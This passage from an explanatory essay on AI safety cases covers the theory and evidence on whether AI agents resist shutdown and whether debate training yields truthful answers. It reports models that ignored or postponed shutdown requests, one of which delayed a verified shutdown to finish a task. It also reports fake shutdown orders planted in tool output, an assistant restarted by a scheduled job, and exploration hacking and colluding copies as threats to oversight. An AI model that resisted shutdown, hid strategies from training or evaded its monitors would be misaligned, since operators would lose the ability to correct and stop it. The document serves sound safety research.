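2. The outcome after a press is the same in each gamble, except for what the agent did to the button. The agent doesn't care about that, so it likes all three versions equally. The same is true of the outcome without a press.
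3. Suppose the agent prefers no press. By better chances, it prefers the gamble in which a press is least likely, which is preventing.
4. Thornley also assumes that an agent never chooses an option when it prefers another one that is available. It therefore always tries to prevent the press.
5. If the agent prefers a press, the same reasoning leads it to cause one.

Any preference is enough, however slight. With the numbers from before, the agent would still interfere if continuing were worth 4.001 and shutdown 4.

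Thornley's second result, the preference theorem, shows why a useful agent will seldom have the indifference to shutdown that a company might hope for. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any improvement to the long life makes the agent prefer it, and any worsening makes the agent prefer the short one. The payment of 6 was fragile for the same reason.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and between lives of the same length it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent can be indifferent in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has some preference about when it shuts down.

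Tampering usually takes time or resources, which might deter an agent, but the patience theorem shows that this protection is limited. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at its second step than 50 at its first. Suppose also that, after discovering 50 facts, it is indifferent between shutting down at once and idling for a step first. By transitivity, it would give up the 50 facts at the first step to stay on and discover 101 at the second. More patient agents will give up more to stay on, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

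The fact-finding agent is good at its job and faithful to the goal its designers gave it, so it undercuts the argument that "the assistant competently pursues the goals we gave it, so it will not resist shutdown". Thornley accepts that an agent that always did what people wanted would shut down when they wanted it to, but doubts that anyone can be confident they have built one.

### What good behaviour in training leaves open

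The company might argue instead that the assistant will stop in new situations because it stopped whenever anyone asked it to during training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines this inference using the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. The company can't tell from the training record which of these goals the agent learned.

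Suppose an agent reaches a situation unlike any in its training. It can shut down, or it can enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. One compatible goal gives a reward of 10 for shutting down, which the agent can collect only once, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3 per step in the rooms. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so staying in a room is worth

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

times its reward. The best room is worth 6, so this agent shuts down.

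If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the rooms, that room becomes worth 20 and the agent stays on. The swapped goal fits the training record equally well, because the agent never visited any of these places in training. There are three possible swaps, so each goal that favours shutdown has three counterparts that oppose it. If the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits the record, it will avoid shutdown with a probability of at least ¾. If there are n places that the agent can keep returning to, and it gives enough weight to future rewards, the probability is at least n/(n + 1).

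Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal, and is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative. The agent gives enough weight to the future, and it can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) comments that their result replaces one idealisation with another. Earlier theorems assumed that agents act optimally, while this one assumes that they learn some goal compatible with their training.

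### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will walk away from an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. More possible uses for the snake, such as scaring children, hardly change that. Language models also learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, though not perfectly. If the battery assistant stopped on request in a hundred kinds of task, that is evidence about whether it will stop in the next kind, but it would be no evidence if all compatible goals were equally likely.

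This objection is convincing, so nobody should use n/(n + 1) as a forecast. But the theorem can still be a defeater, because the company's inference fails if even one compatible goal leads the agent to avoid shutdown in the new situation. Agents sometimes learn unintended goals. Krakovna and Kramar describe one that was trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

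Against Thornley, Thorstad argues that a request to shut down changes what the agent believes. Take the agent that values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4. An urgent request might convince it that continuing has a 20% chance of causing an accident worth −100. Continuing would then be worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

so the agent would prefer to shut down. The tampering theorem still holds, but it now predicts that the agent will help the operators.

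A request can also change which actions the agent objects to. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that respects people's wishes might not mind tampering with a button in general, yet object to doing so after someone has asked it to stop. The tampering theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to button manipulation, so it wouldn't apply to such an agent.

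Thornley's best reply is that a request helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. Carey gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The operators know which, and the agent treats their instructions as evidence. However, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the agent takes the risky action whatever the operators tell it. For the same reason, it ignores an order to shut down, even though errors like this are why operators need a shutdown button.

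An agent may also act before anyone asks it to shut down. In Thorstad's model, the operators can make a request before the agent decides whether to tamper. A patient agent that expected a request next week could act this week to prevent it. An agent that trusted its operators' judgement would want to hear from them, but one with the faulty sign would see no benefit in listening.

Thornley had already considered training agents to dislike tampering, and thinks it can be only part of a solution. An agent that learns not to block the button may still hide bad behaviour, make threats, build a decoy button or enlist other agents. Training against each of these might produce a list of specific dislikes rather than a general dislike of tampering. Even a general dislike might be too weak if the agent finds an opportunity far more valuable than any in its training.

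Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific dislike only if their agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That is a reasonable answer to the people Thorstad is arguing against, who use the theorems to predict catastrophe. They must show that real agents meet the theorems' assumptions, which the theorems themselves don't establish.

In a safety case, the burden of proof is on the company. Thornley says that to be sure an agent won't tamper with the button, we must be sure that it violates at least one of the assumptions. The battery company could claim that its assistant violates one because it cares whether it has tampered. It would then need evidence for that claim, and the theorems undercut "we trained it well" as evidence.

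### Do current models resist?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

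Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. When they explained that complying meant continuing to request the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. A model that was trying to preserve itself should have resisted more in that case, so much of the original result probably came from confusion about which instruction mattered more.

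In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models. They cut off records of coding work at different points, inserted a request to shut down, and recorded whether the model stopped, postponed the shutdown, refused or carried on working. The model could also ask a controller to check the request's digital signature to tell a real order from a fake one. Each model was tested on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings of the request and ten positions for each, giving 63,000 tests across the seven models.

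Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on real developers' sessions and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran some tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or query result that the model had to read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

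| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped by a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

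Without a signature check, a model that stops readily for its operators will often stop for anyone who can put text in its input. Fable 5 ignored many plain requests but complied with every request on these tasks whose signature it could check. The battery company's drills therefore need to use the same kind of message that operators would send in an emergency.

Uncertainty about who sent the request doesn't explain all the failures. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of failures came after the controller had confirmed the signature. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a fix it had finished. Across the three sets of tasks, 12% to 26% of failures came with an explanation that put the task first. Thornley's theorems would lead you to expect this motive, although a model's explanation may not be the real cause of what it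 did.

These tests measured whether models ignored or delayed a request. They didn't test whether a model would disable a switch, copy itself elsewhere or deceive an operator, so low failure rates are only weak evidence against tampering of that kind.

The company's six drills are even weaker evidence. A model that failed to comply 11.7% of the time would have a 47% chance of passing all six, and one that failed 1% of the time would have a 94% chance. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 successful drills in a row, on tasks chosen at random from the assistant's normal work.

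### Agents that care only about lives of the same length

Each of Thornley's three theorems has assumptions that a designer could try to violate. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes violating completeness by giving the agent preferences only between lives of the same length. The agent might prefer a short life with five facts to a short life with four, but it would have no preference between either of these and any long life.

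People have gaps of this kind in their preferences. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of numerical values can represent these preferences, because if pistachio were worth the same as both kinds of mint, the two mints would be worth the same as each other. Improving one of two options therefore doesn't have to create a preference between them, so the balance is no longer fragile.

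Thornley counts an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to choose this way in gridworlds, which are simple games on a small grid. In one gridworld, the agent has two moves before it shuts down, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move and can reach a coin worth 4.

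The agent plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering earlier rounds. Its reward in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, and m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length. k is the number of available lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant, 0.9. With two lengths, the first factor in round 2 is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, if the agent repeats its earlier choice, and 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, if it switches. Because the agent can't remember which length it chose before, it does best by choosing at random and then collecting as much as possible.

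The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how agents performed in 200 grids they had not seen. They scored about 0.75 for how randomly they chose between lengths, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means an even split. They collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for agents with an ordinary reward.

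In practice, an agent can rarely choose exactly when it will shut down and can usually only change the probabilities. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never gives up anything it values just to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown. It acts as if it could not affect the chance of shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues tested this on four language models. In one question, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave its report with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would leave it with a 9. The model can spend time on a script that reduces the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5 but lowers the score for both shutdown times, so a neutral agent would decline.

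The training helped, but the models still accepted such offers in most of their answers. Qwen3-14B accepted them in 87% of answers after training with an ordinary reward and 68% after training with the new one. For Gemma 4 12B, the rate fell only from 98% to 93%. The researchers reran these experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused some earlier results. Thornley's proof covers agents that meet its conditions exactly, which these models do not.

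The method also lowers the agent's performance, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. In the example grid, an ordinary agent presses the button every time and collects 4, while a neutral one presses it half the time and averages 3. Thorstad notes that the loss grows without limit as the second coin becomes more valuable. With only two lengths, though, the neutral agent still averages at least half of what the ordinary one collects.

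Thornley would answer that the coin-tossing is part of training, and that an agent facing real uncertainty works as well as it can for as long as it runs. Such an agent could still be less useful, because it might not spend time asking for more computing time when a job needs it. Cullen and colleagues have not yet measured their agents' everyday usefulness. In the online discussion of their paper, a defender of the approach also concedes that these preferences alone don't stop an agent from creating helper agents.

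### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's corrigibility guarantees, also from 2025, drop a different assumption by making the agent value the off switch directly. The agent scores its options separately on deferring to people, keeping the switch available, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing its task. The weights fall so steeply down this list that no gain on a later item can make up for a loss on an earlier one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 point and tampering with the switch loses 10, tampering leaves the agent at least 9 points worse off even when the whole task depends on it.

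Nayebi proves that an agent maximising this combined score accepts shutdown in a simple game. Over many steps, the proof puts an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the agent has learned each score with only a small error. This addresses Thornley's worry that a dislike of tampering might be too weak, but not the worry that it might not be general enough, because the learned score still has to count a decoy button or a misleading argument as tampering. The battery company can't use the guarantee for its current assistant, which wasn't built to maximise such a score.

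### Shutdown that does not depend on the assistant

Carey and Everitt distinguish between whether the agent decides to obey and whether the system shuts down. Operators can unplug a robot whatever it decides. The tampering theorem applies only if the agent's actions can change the chance of a press, so that f is less than g and g is less than h. If a physical switch cuts power to the assistant's servers and nothing the assistant does can affect the switch or the people using it, all three numbers are equal and the theorem does not apply.

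| Claim or argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant competently pursues the goals we gave it, so it will not resist shutdown | Defeats | Thornley's fact-finding agent does the same and has reason to resist |
| It always stopped on request in training, so it will stop in any new situation | Defeats | Goals that oppose shutdown can fit the same training record |
| We compensate it exactly for shutting down, so it will leave the button alone | Narrows | This holds only where tampering brings no side benefit |
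| We trained it to have no preference about when it shuts down, so it will not pay to delay shutdown | Leaves a residual doubt | The proof needs exact conditions, and trained language models often still paid |
| It passed 300 random drills, so it will nearly always comply in similar work | Does not reach | The claim is about a measured rate, not about every situation |
| Operators can cut its power with a switch that it cannot affect | Does not reach | The agent's preferences make no difference to the switch |

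As with the testing claim, the first two verdicts are too harsh if the argument is meant only to make its conclusion likely.

Carey's example shows how much an independent switch can help. With the faulty sign and no override, the operators expect to lose whatever they do. If the agent must stop on command, they can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it ignores them. They then get a payoff of 1 in the 90% of cases where the agent works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can find a way around the switch, they expect to lose again.

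The battery company therefore has to show that there is no such route. It should delete the scheduled job that restarted the assistant during the third drill, and make sure the assistant can't start copies of itself on machines the switch doesn't control. Engineers can check both without knowing anything about the assistant's goals.

Operators are harder to isolate from an assistant's influence than servers are. An assistant that writes reports for them can influence whether they think a shutdown is necessary, and so how likely they are to press the shutdown button. The company can reduce this influence by giving operators independent information, such as the server log, and by setting rules in advance for when they must cut the power. Without such measures, the company can claim that operators are able to stop the assistant, but not that they will do so when they should.

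Shutting the system down also has to be safe. Carey and Everitt prove that a system does no harm on average if it obeys shutdown requests, people make those requests whenever they should, and shutdown is harmless at any time. They include the last condition because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the battery company lets its assistant run the cooling for a cell under test, shutting the assistant down could start a fire. The cooling needs its own controller before operators can safely switch the assistant off at any time.

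## Claims that debate training rewards true answers: a defeater written into a safety case

The battery company's last claim is that training rewarded its assistant for true answers. Two copies of the model argued opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewarded the winner. The company infers that the assistant learned to tell the truth, but that follows only if true answers tend to win.

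Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate training in 2018 for questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two years later, researchers testing it found that a false answer can win with an argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. When the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case based on debate in 2025, it listed the problem as a threat to a particular step and designed the case around it. This sketch documents the influence of a theoretical obstacle more clearly than any other safety case.

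### How a debate narrows a question down

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that submits a long change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The model defends the function by tracing through it, and the opponent objects to one call to a software library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version in a minute without reading the program.

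Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle extremely hard questions with a judge who has little time, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real models lack. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) add in *How to Avoid Debate* that the method needs two equally capable models, one of which argues for the truth.

### A false claim that nobody can pin down

Suppose debater A claims that a 617-digit number N is prime, when it is really the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can quickly discover that the claim is false. Dividing 2^(p−1) by an odd prime p always leaves a remainder of 1. To test 15, we divide 2¹⁴ by 15. Since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, or 15 × 1,092 + 4, the remainder is 4, which shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests work on 617-digit numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to find the factors of a number like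 N.

A can defend the false claim like this:

1. A divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Nine of these claims are true. The other is false, because that range contains the smaller prime.
2. Debater B has to choose one claim to dispute. If every range is equally likely to contain the factor, as far as anyone can tell, B picks a true claim nine times in ten.
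3. A divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges, and B chooses again.
4. After about 300 rounds, A is defending a claim about a single number, that it does not divide N. The judge does the division, finds that A is right, and declares A the winner.

B wins only if every guess is correct, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Anyone who could reliably choose the false claim could use the same method to factor N. Neither A nor B knows where the factor is, and A can win without knowing.

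In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a similar example but doubted that it would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn that factors are hard to find and that B's failure to find one means little. They worried more about physics debates between people, where they could build an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every question they had been studying.

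In their method, the debater defends a wrong answer by choosing a subclaim that would probably be true if that answer were correct, and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains many plausible false statements, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

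An honest argument can look much the same. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right, and an opponent says that one is probably wrong but can't say which. The judge checks 50 steps at random and finds no mistake. This would always happen if the argument were sound, but it would also happen 95% of the time if one step were wrong, so the check gives almost no evidence either way. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single small step.

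None of this proves that overseeing AI is impossible. Barnes and Christiano gave examples and a recipe, but no remedy. The problem they described affects protocols in which a debater has to point to the flaw to win. For those protocols, if factoring is hard, the prime number example is enough to undercut the inference that a debater who wins is telling the truth. Doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, but it gives up the advantage of examining only a small part.

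### How the problem shaped a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI company whose slightly superhuman model does AI research for it. The model might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The company trained the model by debate and keeps training it during use. The case rests on four claims:

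1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The company can't check debate's answers to show that good play means few wrong ones, because it uses debate only when people can't check the answers. The sketch therefore compares debate with an imaginary procedure called M, which generates every possible argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about every path through them. With ten subclaims per claim and five rounds, M would follow 100,000 paths, while a debate follows one. The company has to show that debate gives nearly the same results as M, and that results close to M's are mostly true.

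Buhl and colleagues call obfuscated arguments "the primary failure mode" for the subclaim that debate reproduces M's results. In the prime number example, M would examine every range, find the factor and reject A's claim, but the debate would almost certainly accept it.

Because of this threat, the sketch uses a new protocol, prover-estimator debate, and requires a mathematical proof that the protocol approximates M. It also requires stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims do not change M's answer. Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first to use theory about training, instead of test results, as its central evidence.

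### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the protocol a month after the sketch. It gives the two models different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator states how probable it is that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimate favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
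3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Those probabilities imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction that the prover named, the estimator pays the prover in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim to examine next, and they repeat the process with higher stakes.
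6. In the last round, a human judges a simple claim, and the payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the human's answer.

The estimator only has to give suitably uncertain estimates of where the flaw is, without finding it, and the prover has to find a mistake in those estimates.

In the prime number example, the estimator runs the quick test and assigns a probability of 0 to the claim that N is prime. When the prover lists its ten ranges, the estimator assigns each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9, because exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one. Together, these estimates still imply a probability of 0 that N is prime, so there is no inconsistency for which the prover could get a reward.

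Suppose the prover now picks a range, says that 0.9 is too low, and the judge could settle the matter at once. Nine times in ten the claim about that range is true and the prover gains 0.1. Otherwise the prover loses 0.9. On average it gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 0.9 is too high also gives an average of 0. The prover could do better only if it had some idea where the factor was. But the theorem allows the estimator to consult the prover's strategy, so the estimator could use that knowledge too.

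The main theorem bounds the prover's average reward. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ (rho) a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors, explained below.

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and has a sufficiently stable argument, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator of limited size keeps its average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the fraction of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η can be as small as you like if the estimator is large enough.

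With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 (about 0.0039) per question. A prover that is wrong 30% of the time earns at most 0.0027 plus η, so it would do better by being honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the conditions hold for nearly all questions, a prover that plays about as well as possible against the estimator's best replies will give very few wrong answers.

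### What the repair costs: stability

A split of a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each subclaim leads to an error probability of at most ρε in the original claim. This bound has to hold even if the subclaims' errors tend to occur together.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies are sound and support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the answer. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is 0.66, so the chance that at least 17 are wrong is at most 0.66/17, or 3.9%. This makes ρ about 3.9. If only 50 studies support the drug, a single mistake changes the answer, and ρ is 50. For a chain of reasoning in which every step has to be right, ρ is the number of steps.

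An honest prover can lose with a sensitive argument. Suppose 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, all 50 are sound, and the debate has one round of splitting under rules set for ρ = 4. The estimator wrongly assumes that exactly one of the 50 is flawed and gives each a 2% chance of being the flawed one. Whichever study the prover picks, the judge finds it sound and the prover gains only 0.02. A stable argument would have guaranteed 1/16, or 0.0625.

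The limit on a dishonest prover's reward does not depend on stability, so unstable questions make the protocol less useful without letting false answers win. The sketch assumes that the protocol returns no answer to them. If the battery company's assistant declined to say whether a new cell could overheat, a scientist would have to test the cell, which is slower but not dangerous. This protection works only if the company treats a low reward as a failure. If it deploys the model anyway, the theorem does not guarantee anything about the model's answers. Declining to answer can also cause harm when someone needs an answer quickly.

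Barnes made a related point in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the online announcement of the protocol. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it solved the original examples, where it was hard to tell honest complicated arguments from obfuscated ones. When both arguments are unstable, the protocol still can't tell them apart and rejects both.

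An earlier version of the proof had an error in its main theorem, according to the July 2026 revision. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others), while the corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake. If a company had filed the earlier proof as evidence in its safety case, the error would have been an undermining defeater, even though nothing about the company's AI had changed.

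### What the repair costs: computation

The estimator in the theorem may need far more computation than the prover. Its size grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. The power of 2 arises because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. With nine subclaims, three rounds, ρ = 4 and a target of 95% correct answers, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁸ times n, ignoring a constant factor. A smaller estimator might be good enough, but the theorem doesn't promise one. With 99 subclaims, the power of 2 alone is 2²⁹⁷, so the protocol needs splits with only a few parts.

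The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the estimator. Its procedure starts with one that treats every combination as equally likely. Each step finds a test, based on the prover's strategy, that can distinguish the estimates from the true answers, and adjusts the estimates to pass it. No such test remains after a limited number of adjustments, so the finished estimator is reasonably small. But every adjustment requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could run this procedure.

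The theorem therefore supports the sketch's subclaim that a suitable pair of models exists. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce them.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train such a pair using small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger commercial models judged the final claims. Training had little effect. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

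Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, but their experiment is too small to show that. They updated the prover only once every five rounds of training, so at most 20 times for the smallest model, and they list model size and computing power as limitations. They also say the results don't refute the theory, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment does show that rewarding models according to the protocol isn't enough to make them play it well.

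### A simpler protocol and a limit on all such protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator with an opponent that doesn't have to estimate whether anything is true. Debater A splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Debater B wins immediately if it shows that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise, B picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

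In the drug example with 66 supporting studies out of 99, if A's conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 studies must be flawed or fail to support it. This gives B at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false subclaim. Under rules that limit ρ to 4, B has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim over three rounds. An honest A with stable arguments never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate. About 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching a false claim, whereas examining every path would take 99³, or 970,299, judgements.

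This guarantee applies to each question separately, while the theorem about prover-estimator debate covers only the average over many questions. B's strategy also works whatever A does, so training doesn't have to find a separate reply to each of A's strategies. The protocol still handles only stable arguments.

Li and colleagues also proved that this restriction is hard to avoid. Their result covers arguments with d rounds of splitting in which ρ is at least some fixed number at every split and each path ends in a different question for the judge. For these arguments, any method that learns about human judgement only by asking needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgements to be right 95% of the time. For three rounds of splits as delicate as the one with 50 studies, that is 112,500 judgements. An honest opponent that can see the entire argument doesn't reduce this number.

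Unlike the obfuscated arguments problem, this is an impossibility theorem, but there are several possible ways around it. Debater A may have a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, so that no human has to judge them. The theorem also shows only that every method fails for some possible pattern of human judgements, so an opponent that has learned to predict real judges might do well on the pattern that occurs in practice.

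### Oversight without a debate

Other researchers have removed the second debater. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no efficient proof system of this kind works for every computation that consults an outside source, such as human judgement. The reason is again sensitivity. If the result depends on each of a million human answers, a checker has to check them all.

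But if the result would stay the same when a small fraction of the answers changed, a single untrusted model can prove its result to a checker that looks at only a few of them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient by saving the model's state. The checker asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit its first. In the paper's experiments, an image classifier stood in for the human judge. The largest computation called the classifier about 67 million times, but the checker typically needed only about 76 calls to verify a result.

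These proofs show that obfuscated arguments don't make oversight impossible. But the proofs can't replace debate in the sketch, because the model has to carry out the whole computation before proving its result, and M is too large for any model to carry out. Guan and colleagues' method also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

### Defeaters that remain open

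Even a complete solution to obfuscation would leave much of the safety case unsupported. Buhl and colleagues list many other defeaters and say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

| Defeater | Claim it threatens | Why it remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training might never reach the best strategies | The model plays well | The theorem shows only that suitable models exist |
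| Exploration hacking: the model avoids trying strategies that training would reward | The model plays well | Nobody knows how to guarantee that it has tried them |
| Human judges make systematic errors | Good play means few wrong answers | Judges may share biases that nobody has noticed |
| The simulated judge misrepresents what people would decide | Good play means few wrong answers | A capable judge model might collude with the debaters |
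| A word changes its meaning from one subclaim to another | Good play means few wrong answers | Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise this |
| Important questions may lack stable arguments | Good play means few wrong answers | The sketch has no evidence on this yet |
| Copies of the model coordinate across resets | Errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | They might do so without communicating, since they are so alike |

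Exploration hacking could affect either debater. Suppose a counterargument would reveal that the model's research papers are misleading. If the copy playing the opponent never tries that counterargument, training can't reward it, and both copies may appear to have reached their best play. One possible test is to train the opponent further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the opponent probably had few good counterarguments left to try. But an opponent that was deliberately holding back might keep doing so.

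Human error is a problem even if debate reproduces M perfectly. Random mistakes by judges should average out during training, but shared biases won't. If battery engineers tend to accept any reassuring claim about a familiar cell design, M will accept such claims too, and training will reward the assistant for making them. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

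The results bear on the battery company's truthfulness claim as follows.

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant won its debates by defending claims that its opponent couldn't refute, so those claims were true | Defeats, if factoring is hard | In the prime number example, a false claim wins in the same way |
| We trained it with prover-estimator debate, so it gives true answers | Leaves a residual doubt | Nobody has shown that training finds the right strategies |
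| It reached the best strategies on stable questions with reliable judges, so it answers nearly all such questions correctly | Does not reach | The corrected theorem supports this inference |
| A few human judgements can settle any argument, however delicate | Defeats | Li and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number needed |

The company used the older kind of debate, so its training records don't support its claim. Changing the protocol would help, but the sketch also assumes that a small number of wrong answers can't do serious harm. At 1.5 million requests a year, an assistant that is right 99% of the time will give 15,000 wrong answers, and one of those could start a fire. The company needs a separate safeguard against dangerous answers, such as a test of the cell or a thermal switch.

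## Recording the defeater and repairing the argument

The battery company has unresolved defeaters against its testing, backdoor and truthfulness claims, and nobody has yet deleted the scheduled job that restarted the assistant during the third drill.

The order in which the company deals with these matters, because some repairs are so large that they waste work already done on others. Whatever the order, the top claim stays unsupported until the company has dealt with all of them.

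### Which defeater to deal with first

Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that challenge a step in the reasoning, because those can make the whole argument invalid. Next come defeaters whose repair would mean restructuring the argument or redesigning much of the system. The company then scores whatever is left:

score = (probability + impact) / effort.

Probability is the chance that the defeater is correct. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if someone refuted the defeater, and effort is the team's estimate of the work needed to find out whether it is correct. All three run from 0 to 1, and a team can give them different weights.

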